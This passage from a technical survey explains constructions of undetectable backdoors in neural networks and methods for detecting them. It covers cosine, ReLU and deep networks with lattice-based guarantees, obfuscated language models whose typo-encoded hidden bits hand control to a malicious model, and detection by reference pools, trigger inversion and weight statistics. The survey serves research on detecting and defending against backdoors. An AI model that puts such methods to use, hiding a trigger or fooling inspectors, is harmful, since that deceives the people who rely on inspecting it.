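The proof also depends on leaving the first layer untrained, whereas training usually adjusts the random weights too. Further training by any efficient method wouldn't make the tampering detectable, because the same argument would apply to the resulting network. However, it could easily break the backdoor. If training moves the inner product of some $g_i$ with the key by one half, that cosine no longer changes sign. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could plant a backdoor in the starting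 weights that survives training. Bogdanov and colleagues note that both of their white-box constructions are also limited to one hidden layer.

### Which tests fail, and when lattice reduction works

Spectral tests are among the best-known defences against backdoors planted through altered data. They look for a direction in which the data, or the network's internal activity, varies more than it should. On the first layer, such a test would measure the cloud's spread in every direction and look for an outlier.

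It would fail because many thin stripes, weighted by a bell curve, have almost exactly the same spread as a smooth bell curve. Bruna and colleagues calculated that, for stripes of zero thickness, the difference shrinks roughly as $\gamma^2 e^{-\pi\gamma^2}$. In 100 dimensions, their theorem requires at least 20 stripes per unit of length. At that density, the spread along the secret direction differs from the normal value by less than one part in $10^{500}$, and no network has enough cosines for an inspector to measure so small a difference.

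The test works when the stripes are further apart. Its running time is $e^{\gamma^2}$, up to constants in the exponent, so it is faster than exhaustive search when $\gamma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The theorem's requirement is therefore close to the best possible.

Bruna and colleagues also ruled out a much larger family of tests, called statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the cloud. If the stripes are about as dense as the theorem requires, such a test needs exponentially many averages, even if each average is exponentially precise. This result does not depend on any unproven assumption. Many standard statistical methods use only averages, so an inspector needs a different kind of method to find the stripes.

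One such method is lattice reduction. The LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, adds and subtracts whole-number multiples of given vectors to produce short ones. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) states that the algorithm is guaranteed to find a vector at most $2^{n/2}$ times as long as the shortest nonzero one possible. This guarantee is weak, but it is enough to solve CLWE when there is no noise.

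Suppose that $\beta = 0$ and that an inspector has $n+1$ samples. LLL finds an integer combination of the points $y$ that equals a very short vector $\bar y$. The same combination of the numbers $z$ gives $\gamma\langle \bar y, s\rangle$ mod 1. Because $\bar y$ is so short, $\gamma\langle \bar y, s\rangle$ lies well between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so reducing it mod 1 leaves it unchanged. The inspector now has an exact linear equation for $s$, and $n$ such equations determine $s$.

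The multiples can be exponentially large, and they amplify any noise in the samples. Bruna and colleagues say the method still works when the noise is exponentially small. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) calls it "brittle" and notes that it breaks down when the noise shrinks only as an inverse polynomial, such as $1/n^2$. The hardness proof applies to noise of this size. According to *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), the standard lower bound for statistical query algorithms becomes vacuous when the layers have no thickness, and LLL solves that case quickly. Neither the LLL result nor the hardness proof covers noise that is smaller than every inverse polynomial but not exponentially small.

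The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe has inverse-polynomial noise, so LLL is not known to work against it. An inspector could still use LLL to look for much thinner stripes, but weights stored in the common 32-bit format carry rounding errors of up to about one part in ten million, which would probably defeat the method in high dimensions.

### Random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction for networks that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is far more common than the cosine in modern networks. The network has a random first layer, averages the ReLU outputs, and returns $+1$ if the average exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold depends on the data.

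In the backdoored version, the cloud of first-layer weights is slightly stretched rather than striped. Along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, its variance is $1+\theta$ instead of 1, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The key holder adds a multiple of that direction to the input, which makes the numbers entering the ReLUs vary more. Because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, more variation raises the average output. If the inputs to the ReLUs follow a bell curve centered at zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. A large enough addition takes this average over the threshold, which changes the network's answer from $-1$ to $+1$. The key holder can't use this method to change $+1$ to $-1$, but a refused loan applicant only needs the first change.

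Finding the secret direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, and sparse PCA looks for one that involves few coordinates. Spectral tests can miss the secret direction when the cloud has about as many points as dimensions. At that size, chance makes even a cloud with no secret direction look noticeably stretched in some directions, and the stretch along a secret direction can be lost among them.

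The hardness of sparse PCA follows in turn from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose any two people in a large group are friends with probability one half, and $k$ of the people may then have all been made friends with each other. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether this has happened when $k$ is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 for a group of a million.

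The ReLU guarantee appears too broad as stated. It covers keys that involve, for example, 32 coordinates out of a million, and it allows $\theta = 1$. If the direction is spread evenly over those 32 coordinates, the weights in each have a variance of about 1.03 instead of 1. With a million rows of weights, an inspector can measure each coordinate's variance to within about 0.0014, so these 32 would stand out by more than 20 standard errors. A smaller $\theta$ would escape this check, but the proof requires adding a vector of length greater than $1/\theta$ to an input of length 1, so the altered input would be even further from the original.

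The network is also a poor classifier because, by the formula above, its average is about 0.40 on every honest input of length 1, apart from small random deviations. Anyone can raise the average without a key by making the input longer. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction and offer it to show that their approach is general.

Its assumption also has weaker support than the one behind the cosine result. The planted clique conjecture is about random graphs, and no known result derives it from the difficulty of worst-case problems, whereas the lattice proof does this for CLWE. An algorithm can solve planted clique by examining every group of about $2\log_2 N$ people among $N$, which takes more than polynomial time but far less than exponential time. The best known algorithms for the lattice problems take time exponential in the dimension. Cryptographers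 have also studied lattice problems closely while choosing standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and an efficient attack on these problems would have consequences far beyond machine learning.

### Whether the key gives its holder an advantage

An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily a useful one. Honest networks have adversarial examples too, so a key is worth having only if it does better than an attack that anyone could carry out. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by backdoor strength. In their setting, the attacker wants two different inputs with nearly the same output. Let $\delta_0$ be the largest difference in output that the key holder ever has to accept, and let $\delta_1$ be a difference so small that nobody without the key can feasibly achieve it. The strength is

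$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0}.$$

If the key holder always gets within 0.001 and nobody else can feasibly get within 0.1, the strength is 100. The paper considers a backdoor meaningful only if its strength is above 1. For a backdoor that flips decisions, the natural equivalent of this measure compares how far attackers with and without the key have to move the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what an attacker without the key could do. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the strength of the CLWE construction is below one, meaning that an efficient attacker who has never seen the key can do better than the trainer who planted it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

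They state this without a derivation, but the formula for the network suggests a reason. Moving an input by a distance $r$ in any direction shifts each cosine by a random amount, typically about $r$ periods. After a move of half a unit, the cosines' new values have a correlation of less than 1% with the old ones. The weighted sum is then close to a fresh random draw, so trying a few random moves of that length would probably flip the decision. The key is much longer than half a unit. If it alters $k$ coordinates, its length is $2\sqrt k$, which is at least 2. Inputs also have to lie closer together than the key's length for the cosines to carry useful information about them, so an altered input may look unlike any real one.

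So the distance of about $\sqrt d$, to which Goldwasser and colleagues compared their own smaller change, is a poor baseline here. Geometry guarantees an adversarial example within that distance, but much closer ones can exist, and cosine networks seem to have them.

The key still has practical advantages. The same addition works on every input that meets the theorem's condition, and a customer can use it without a copy of the model or any computation. An attacker without the key needs access to the model and has to search separately for each input. Snoogle has that access because it can keep a copy of any model it delivers. It could train the bank's network honestly, search its copy for adversarial examples and sell those instead. The bank cannot rule out tampering by inspecting a cosine network, but the tampering may do the bank little more harm than an honestly trained one already allows.

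## Proofs about deep networks

The backdoor in the cosine network works only with one hidden layer, and an attacker can do better without its key. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can avoid both weaknesses in a class of deep networks. Kalavasis and colleagues had already covered deep networks and language models in 2024 by a different method that relies on obfuscation. Each proof shows that backdoored models resemble a kind of honestly trained model, so a client should check whether it would have ordered that kind of model.

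### Three conditions on the network

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies to networks whose first layer multiplies an input of $n$ numbers by a random table of weights and returns only $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The honest procedure draws each weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training never changes them. A client with very long inputs could reasonably specify such a layer, because a 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss implies that a random table of this kind shortens the data while roughly preserving distances between data points.

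The later layers must keep the distance between any two outputs within fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs. Within that limit, the trainer can train these layers freely. The ordinary ReLU breaks the condition because it turns every negative number into zero, so the theorem uses the "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. The later layers also can't have fewer outputs than inputs, because they would then map some different inputs to the same output. This excludes most classifiers, which end by reducing hundreds of numbers to a few categories.

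To protect networks against adversarial examples, other researchers have limited how much layers stretch distances. Bogdanov and colleagues need this limit for their proof because it lets them conclude that if two inputs produce nearly equal outputs, the first layer, rather than the later ones, must have brought the inputs together.

Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image file. Without this condition, the key would give no advantage, because a table with fewer outputs than inputs completely ignores some changes to the input, and anyone can find these by solving $m$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. But the solutions normally contain fractions, and they no longer solve the equations once rounded to small whole numbers. Finding small whole-number changes that the table almost ignores is as hard as certain lattice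 problems.

### How well the backdoor hides and how strong it is

As in the cosine network, the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random first layer. The key is a list of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and adding it to any input barely changes the network's output.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, with all their weights, is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and logarithms. They also prove that the backdoor strength, which measures the key holder's advantage over everyone else, is at least roughly

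$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}} \cdot \frac{\alpha^d}{\gamma^{d-1}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of layers, $\alpha$ is the factor in the leaky ReLU, and $\gamma$ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches different directions.

Suppose the first layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, so $m/n = 1/100$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is 0.1. At even odds, then, no inspector is right more than 55% of the time. The term $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{nm} = 1{,}000$ gives about $10^{27}$.

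Depth removes much of this advantage. With $\alpha = 0.01$, every layer divides the guaranteed strength by at least 100. A ten-layer network keeps a strength of about $10^7$, but at 14 layers the guarantee falls below 1 and is meaningless. A deeper network needs a first layer that compresses more. The theorem also assumes that the weights have as many digits as the calculation needs. With 32-bit weights, rounding errors would probably limit the strength in this example to the millions, however few layers the network had.

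More compression makes the backdoor stronger and better hidden, but the distance shrinks slowly. By the same rough formula, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 would require a first layer that turns 10,000 inputs into one number, or a million inputs into 100 numbers.

The closeness of the two distributions doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but the strength requires that nobody without the key can feasibly find one, which the proof derives by assuming that lattice problems are hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve them, anyone could find keys, in honest networks as well as tampered ones, and the trainer would lose its advantage.

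### Counting the possible keys

The proof that the distributions are close depends on how many keys an honest random table has by chance. For a table $A$, let $N(A)$ be the number of lists $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s for which all $m$ entries of $Az$ fall in a narrow band around zero. There are $2^n$ such lists. For any one of them, the $m$ entries are independent draws from a bell curve. If each entry has a probability $q$ of landing in the band, the average number of keys is

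$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 2^n q^m.$$

With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this average is 1 when $q = 2^{-100}$, which is why the strength includes the term $2^{n/m}$. If the band is twice as wide, the average rises to about $2^{100}$. An honest table then has a huge number of keys, though nobody can feasibly find one.

A dishonest trainer needs a table with a key that it already knows. A table with twice as many keys can arise in twice as many ways, so the trainer is twice as likely to deliver it. If $\rho_0$ is the density of honest tables and $\rho_1$ the density of tampered ones, then

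$$\rho_1(A) = \rho_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

If every table had the same number of keys, the fraction would always equal 1 and the two distributions would be identical. Some cryptographic schemes based on number theory have exactly this symmetry. Tables of random real numbers don't, so Bogdanov and colleagues had to show that the number of keys varies little from one honest table to another. They proved that

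$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2} \le 1 + O\!\left(\frac{m}{n}\log\frac{n}{m}\right),$$

apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. The amount by which this ratio exceeds 1 is the variance of $N$ relative to its squared average. In the example with $m/n = 1/100$, the number of keys therefore typically differs from its average by around a tenth, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A standard inequality turns this small variation into the bound on the total variation distance.

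Most of the variation comes from pairs of possible keys that agree in only about half their entries. The keys in each of these pairs are only weakly related, but such pairs vastly outnumber those that agree in most of their entries, where the two keys tend to work or fail together.

### A simple test that nearly reaches the limit

An inspector can gain a small advantage without counting keys by summing the squares of all the weights in the first layer. This sum tends to be slightly smaller for a tampered table than for an honest one, because each row of a tampered table has almost no component along the key, while each row of an honest table varies freely in $n$ independent directions.

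With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the table has a million weights. The honest total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, while the tampered total averages about 999,900. An inspector who rejects low totals therefore has a detection rate at most about three percentage points above the false alarm rate. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test's advantage is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, so nobody can improve their bound on the distance by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

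An advantage of three percentage points is of little use to a client with one model, but it could matter to an authority that sees everything a trainer delivers. If the trainer tampered with 800 networks of this size, using a new key each time, their average total would fall about two standard errors below the value for honestly trained networks. Pooling models doesn't help in the same way against the cosine backdoor, because any fast test has only a negligible advantage, which stays negligible over any polynomial number of models.

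### What the key holder can do

Snoogle's customers want to turn refusals into approvals. A key that leaves the output almost unchanged would let a customer with a strong application change many of its figures and keep nearly the same score, but a refused applicant would still be refused.

The key is more useful against a system designed to detect differences. Some networks turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar images. A service might compare embeddings to decide whether two pictures show the same thing. The key holder can then submit an altered picture that the service treats as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such inputs could produce false matches or missed alarms in sensitive systems.

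The key holder has little control over what the altered input looks like, because it is always the original plus the key or a small multiple of the key. Adding the key once changes each pixel by a single brightness level, which a viewer would hardly notice. Larger multiples change the pixels more and move the output further. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide a stronger form of control in these networks.

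The advantage also depends on the output being detailed. Anyone can find two different photographs that a classifier labels "boot", so a key that preserves only the label gives its holder little advantage. Finding two inputs with almost identical embeddings is much harder.

### The demonstration on clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each 784-pixel image into an embedding. Its frozen first layer reduces the 784 values to 256, and no later layer reduces the number further. During training, a penalty kept the later layers from stretching some directions much more than others.

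To check that the network had learned something useful, the researchers put a linear classifier on top of the embeddings. It classified about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They then made all the images greyer, so that adding an enlarged version of the key wouldn't push black or white pixels out of range. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their published example, a picture of an ankle boot looks different after the key is added, but its embedding is much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot is.

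The demonstration shows that the key works in a trained network, but not that the backdoor is well hidden. Here $m/n$ is about one third, so the rough bound on the distance is 0.57, which guarantees very little. The sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of about 0.16 at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

They say that the gap between matching embeddings could be orders of magnitude smaller than the gap between other images in the same category, depending on how well the backdoor has to be hidden. At such a low level of compression, strengthening the backdoor conflicts with hiding it. By the formula for the average number of keys, an honest table with 784 inputs and 256 outputs usually has keys only if the band extends to about 0.15 standard deviations on either side of zero. Honest tables almost never have much stronger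 keys, so an inspector with unlimited time could prove that the trainer had tampered by finding one.

The same caution applies to the researchers' tests of how hard it is to find a key. They planted very strong keys in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, then ran several algorithms to look for rival keys. The planted keys produced outputs a few hundred million times smaller than those of the best rivals. In smaller layers, with up to 50 inputs, the LLL algorithm recovered a planted key only if the key was extremely strong, and the researchers expect rounding errors to make the algorithm fail in larger layers.

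Those keys were much stronger than any an honest table of that size would contain, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee does not hold for keys this strong. They think it plausible that no fast test could detect the difference, but they have no proof. A standard test for bell-curve data found nothing unusual in any row of a tampered table. This is weak evidence that the tampering is undetectable, because the test checked each row separately and the tampering lies in something all the rows share.

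### The key as proof of ownership

Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use for the key. A trainer who wants to show that a network is its own work can give the key to a verifier. The verifier runs the network on an all-zero input and on the key, then checks that the two outputs are nearly equal. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. If the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody but the trainer could have produced the key.

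A trainer who reveals the key can use this proof only once, because anyone who sees the key can then make the same claim. The trainer could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that one knows a secret without revealing it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect such a proof could be efficient here because the check is simple.

If a client specified an honest random layer, proof of ownership would also be proof of tampering. A trainer with ordinary computing power can't find a key in an honestly drawn table, so a trainer who has one almost certainly didn't draw the table as instructed. An inspector can't get this evidence from the weights and will see it only if the trainer, or someone who bought the key, reveals it.

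### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues place no comparable limits on the architecture or the training method. In their construction, an honest trainer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest trainer follows the same steps, except that it adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

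The proofs use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This alone doesn't hide a backdoor, because a backdoored circuit's output differs from the clean circuit's on some inputs. The proofs therefore also use an intermediate circuit with a lock that no input can open.

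The lock stores a string of bits and opens only if part of the input is a seed from which a pseudorandom generator produces that string. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, there are $2^{128}$ seeds but $2^{256}$ strings, so a truly random string has at most a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of having a seed. A lock that stores a truly random string therefore almost certainly never opens, in which case the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

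The dishonest trainer instead stores a string generated from a secret seed, and that seed opens the lock. No fast test can distinguish generated strings from random ones, so no fast test can distinguish the backdoored network from the honest obfuscated one, even with white-box access. A digital signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the signature-based construction.

For ordinary classifiers, the seed and signature can sit in the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the key holder can hide bits in a prompt by steganography, which conceals one message inside another. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. When the hidden bits open the lock, a second, malicious language model takes over. They don't build such a steganographic method, and they leave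 non-replicability for language models to later work.

The result is very general, but it would be odd for a client to accept an obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private data that someone might extract from the weights. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. These reasons are plausible for a company that sells its own model, but much less so for a trainer using a client's design and data.

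Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this construction are contrived, because even they must contain obfuscated circuits. A client who ordered a plain network could therefore reject the delivered one whether or not it had a backdoor. A client who accepted it would lose most of the benefit of white-box access, since obfuscation is meant to leave someone who has the code with little more than what they could learn from its inputs and outputs.

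The computation required is another obstacle. Cryptographers have constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions they consider well founded, but Bogdanov and colleagues call the existing constructions far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether heuristic obfuscation that needs less computation could lead to a working version.

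### Networks with no special layer

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies pre-trained image classifiers. It proves, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no fast test can reliably distinguish the paper's backdoored models from versions of the original model with random noise added to some weights. However, honest training does not necessarily produce such noisy versions.

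None of these results covers a network trained in the ordinary way, without a frozen random layer, obfuscation or added noise. Kalavasis and colleagues consider it unlikely that a trainer could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor for every possible training procedure. For example, if a procedure involves no random choices, an honest run always gives the same weights, so an inspector with the data can repeat the run and compare. This test counts as fast in the formal sense because it takes no longer than training did, even if the client can't afford to run it.

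Ordinary training does involve random choices, so this argument doesn't settle whether a trainer could hide a backdoor in them. The table compares the white-box results by the honest model each one uses.

| Result | Honest model | What the trainer tampers with | Assumption | Fit to the open-box scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | One random layer of cosines with trained output weights | The random layer | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Good if the client wants this type of network, but the key gives little advantage |
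| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | One random ReLU layer and a threshold | The random layer | Sparse PCA is hard | Weak, because the honest network is a poor classifier |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A deep network with a frozen random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs | The random layer | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for its strength | Good for some embedding networks; excludes most classifiers |
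| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network after obfuscation | The circuit, before obfuscation | Secure indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions; for language models, also a way to hide bits in text | Poor, because a client with a plain specification would reject the honest model too |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A pre-trained image classifier with noise added to some weights | Weights in the final layers | Sparse PCA is hard | Limited, because the client's training procedure would not normally add this noise |

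## Controlled experiments on finished weights

The proofs do not cover ordinary trained networks, so researchers have measured how well inspection works on them. They train some models honestly, plant backdoors in others and run the same test on all of them. Because they know which models have backdoors, they can calculate the test's detection rate and false alarm rate, which a client with one delivered model can't do.

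### Tests on the cosine-network backdoor

Collins and colleagues started with a backdoor that the theory covers. They built the cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues with 64 inputs and 1,200 cosines, planted a key that alters ten of the inputs, and trained the output weights on 6,000 examples. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean network trained on the same data. Adding the real key changed the answer for 87% of inputs, while a random false key changed it for 49%. In a later run that followed the theorem more closely, the real key worked 99.8% of the time.

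Collins and colleagues treat the 49% as chance level and conclude that the backdoor responds only to the right key. The figure also supports the earlier suspicion that this key gives its holder little advantage. If each false key has an independent 49% chance of changing the answer, an attacker who has a copy of the network and tries five false keys will change the answer about 97% of the time.

Collins and colleagues then ran six statistical tests. Two compared the first-layer weights with a bell curve, and a third checked for directions in which the weights varied more than chance would explain. The other three compared the backdoored and clean networks' outputs on held-out inputs by the spread of scores, the share of positive answers and the shape of the confidence margins. None of the six rejected the hypothesis of no difference at the 5% level. They repeated two of the tests on networks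 with up to 128 inputs and keys that altered between 5 and 40 of them, again without a significant result.

This is weak evidence that the backdoor is well hidden, because the backdoor is constructed in a way that these particular tests can't detect. The stripes don't show up in single weights or in the overall spread, and ordinary inputs don't activate the backdoor. The tampering is obvious to anyone with the key. When the researchers checked their sampling, at least 96% of the tampered rows had an inner product with the key close to a whole number plus one half.

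The researchers also ran the tests on pairs of clean networks and again found no significant difference. A test of whether two networks come from the same distribution should accept two clean ones, so this result shows only that the tests don't raise too many false alarms. The researchers argue instead that a sensitive test should sometimes reject such a pair, since two independently drawn networks are never identical. To show that the tests could detect a backdoor, the researchers would have had to run them on a backdoor that the tests should catch, such as a version with widely spaced stripes.

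The networks are also too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply. Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience and warn against inferring any cryptographic security from them. An ordinary computer can easily solve lattice problems in ten dimensions, and there are about 150 billion ways to choose ten inputs out of 64, so a search designed for this network might well find the key. The researchers fixed their tests in advance and did not attempt such a search.

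### Comparing a model with a reference pool

When a client has specified the training procedure, anyone with enough computing power can follow it and see what honestly trained models look like. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine the open-box scenario with a better-equipped inspector, a consumer protection authority that does this. Posing as a client, the authority gives a training company data, an architecture and a full training recipe, then inspects the model that comes back. It can't simply repeat the run and compare the weights, because parallel computing introduces small, unpredictable numerical differences.

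Berta and colleagues looked for semantic backdoors in image classifiers. The trainer plants one by secretly adding pictures of an unrelated kind to one of the categories. A network that should recognise horses might also learn to label fruit and vegetables as horses. Someone who knows about the backdoor can trigger it by submitting a picture of the right kind, without adding a pattern to it.

The authority first trains 14 clean models that differ only in their random numbers, and 14 poisoned models with semantic backdoors of its own choosing. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images and measures the angle between their lists of category scores for each image. The distance $d$ between the models is the standard deviation of these measurements. The score of a suspect model $\theta$ is its median distance from the clean models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{14}$:

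$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i \, d(\theta, \theta_i)$$

The authority picks the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned models in its own pool, and calls the suspect model poisoned if the score exceeds that threshold.

Berta and colleagues report their results as Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. J can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and poisoned models, so a true J of 1 would require that the two distributions not overlap. In a pool of 28 models, a J of 0.86 corresponds to 26 correct decisions. Even 28 correct decisions would show only that the true J is at least 0.80, with 95% confidence.

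The table shows J for two image sets and for K-Arm, an existing detector that looks for small triggers. Imagenette and CIFAR-10 are both collections of photographs in ten categories. Adversarial training uses deliberately altered images to make a network resist adversarial examples.

| Models tested | Held-out images | Generated images | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
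| CIFAR-10, strongest adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Imagenette, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, milder adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt architecture | 0.86 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Faces of 100 people | 0.50 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Imagenette, including trainers who try to avoid detection | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The comparison on held-out images uses only the category scores, which the authority could also get through black-box access, without seeing the weights. The bank could make the same comparison on its held-out applications if it could read the classifier's scores and had a pool of reference models. Comparing full scores often separates clean models from poisoned ones, while counting correct answers does not. In these experiments, knowing the training procedure was more useful than seeing the weights.

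Access to the weights mattered more when the trainer tried to hide the poisoning. Berta and colleagues simulated a trainer who knew the detection method and made the poisoned model imitate a clean one on ordinary images. When the test set included such models, J fell to 0.48 on held-out images. The authority did better with images it generated from the suspect model. It searched for images that the model classified with high confidence but that had unusual internal representations. When a trainer had hidden fruit and vegetables among the horse images, some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit. This method reached a J of 0.72, or 43 correct decisions out of 50, with a much larger pool of 180 models, and averaged 0.68 with a pool of 28.

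On faces, the generated images did little better than guessing, and the original training images worked best, with a J of 0.71. Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after comparing many alternatives on the CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models, so the perfect scores on those models are probably somewhat optimistic. An authority can reduce this problem by choosing a task on which it has already tested its method.

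A reference pool of this kind costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse it for as long as the test task stays secret. The authority also inspects only the model it ordered. If a trainer tampers with one order in ten, chosen at random, a single test order has at most a 10% chance of exposing the tampering, however good the detector is. A trainer who recognises the test can also train that model honestly.

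The method can also flag a model with no backdoor if the trainer stopped training early to cut costs. Berta and colleagues point out that clients would want to know about this too. If the client specified the training procedure, stopping early would breach the order, though it would not be evidence of a backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

Many detectors need no reference pool. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger, an alteration that changes the model's answer on many different inputs. A small sticker makes a BadNets network classify almost any stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a network without a backdoor, an alteration that works on so many pictures would normally have to cover much more of each one. Neural Cleanse (2019), an early detector, reconstructs a candidate trigger for every category and checks whether one of them is an outlier. K-Arm flags the model if it finds a trigger below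 a certain size.

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, describe a version for a developer who has one model and a few clean images. The developer wants a trigger $\Delta$ with a high attack success rate. If $t$ is the category that the attacker wants, this is the share of the $N$ images that the model $f$ assigns to $t$ once they carry the trigger:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : f(x_i + \Delta) = t\}$$

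The search for a patch, for example, then goes as follows:

1. Start with a random patch.
2. Make a small change to one of its pixels, its shape or its position.
3. Put the old and new patches on a small batch of clean images and run them all through the model.
4. Keep the new patch if it has a higher success rate. If it has a lower one, keep it anyway with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards zero.
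5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and call the model backdoored if the final patch succeeds on nearly all images.

The search accepts some worse patches early on so that it doesn't get stuck with a patch that is only slightly better than its neighbours. It also needs a smoothed version of the success rate, because a small improvement to the patch usually doesn't change any of the model's answers, so the plain percentage would stay the same.

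This method needs only black-box access, but an inspector with the weights can calculate which change to each pixel would raise the target category's score, instead of trying changes at random. Inversion can still be slow, because many methods repeat the calculation for every category. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report that Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days on a model with 250 categories.

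Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection in their own tests, which covered patches, blended images, filters, warped images and triggers produced by a learning algorithm. The developer has to describe each type of trigger before searching for it, so the method will probably miss a type that nobody thought to include. K-Arm scored near zero on semantic backdoors because it looks for a small trigger and those backdoors have none. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme that set detection challenges for outside teams, concludes that inversion worked in more than half of the programme's rounds but can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same category or when a trigger resembles ordinary data.

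Trigger inversion would fail against the signature-based backdoor, because every message needs its own signature, so no single pattern works on all inputs. The cosine backdoor does have one alteration that works on almost every input. But finding it would expose the tampering, so the theorem implies that no feasible search can find it in a large enough network.

Finding a trigger that works doesn't prove that the trainer cheated. Popovic and colleagues treat any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether somebody planted it or it arose by accident. This is sensible for a developer deciding whether to use a model. A client who wants to accuse a trainer would also need to know how often honest training produces such a trigger.

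Triggers are harder to find in language models, since any phrase can be one. According to Khilar's paper on reading triggers from weights, discussed below, the best earlier method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Some methods sample text from the model, hoping it will reproduce a trigger memorised during training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

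### Statistics of weights

An inspector can also look for unusual weights without searching for a trigger. The last layer of a classifier is a good place to start, because any backdoor that produces a chosen category has to affect the scores there. This layer receives a list of features $f(x)$ and gives category $i$ the score $w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$. Suppose that the trigger adds $\delta$ to the features. The target category $t$ then beats another category $j$ by

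$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta + (b_t - b_j).$$

If the picture belongs to category $j$, the first term is normally negative and the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by enlarging the weights $w_t$, turning them towards $\delta$, or raising the offset $b_t$. Each of these tends to make the target category's numbers differ from those of the other categories.

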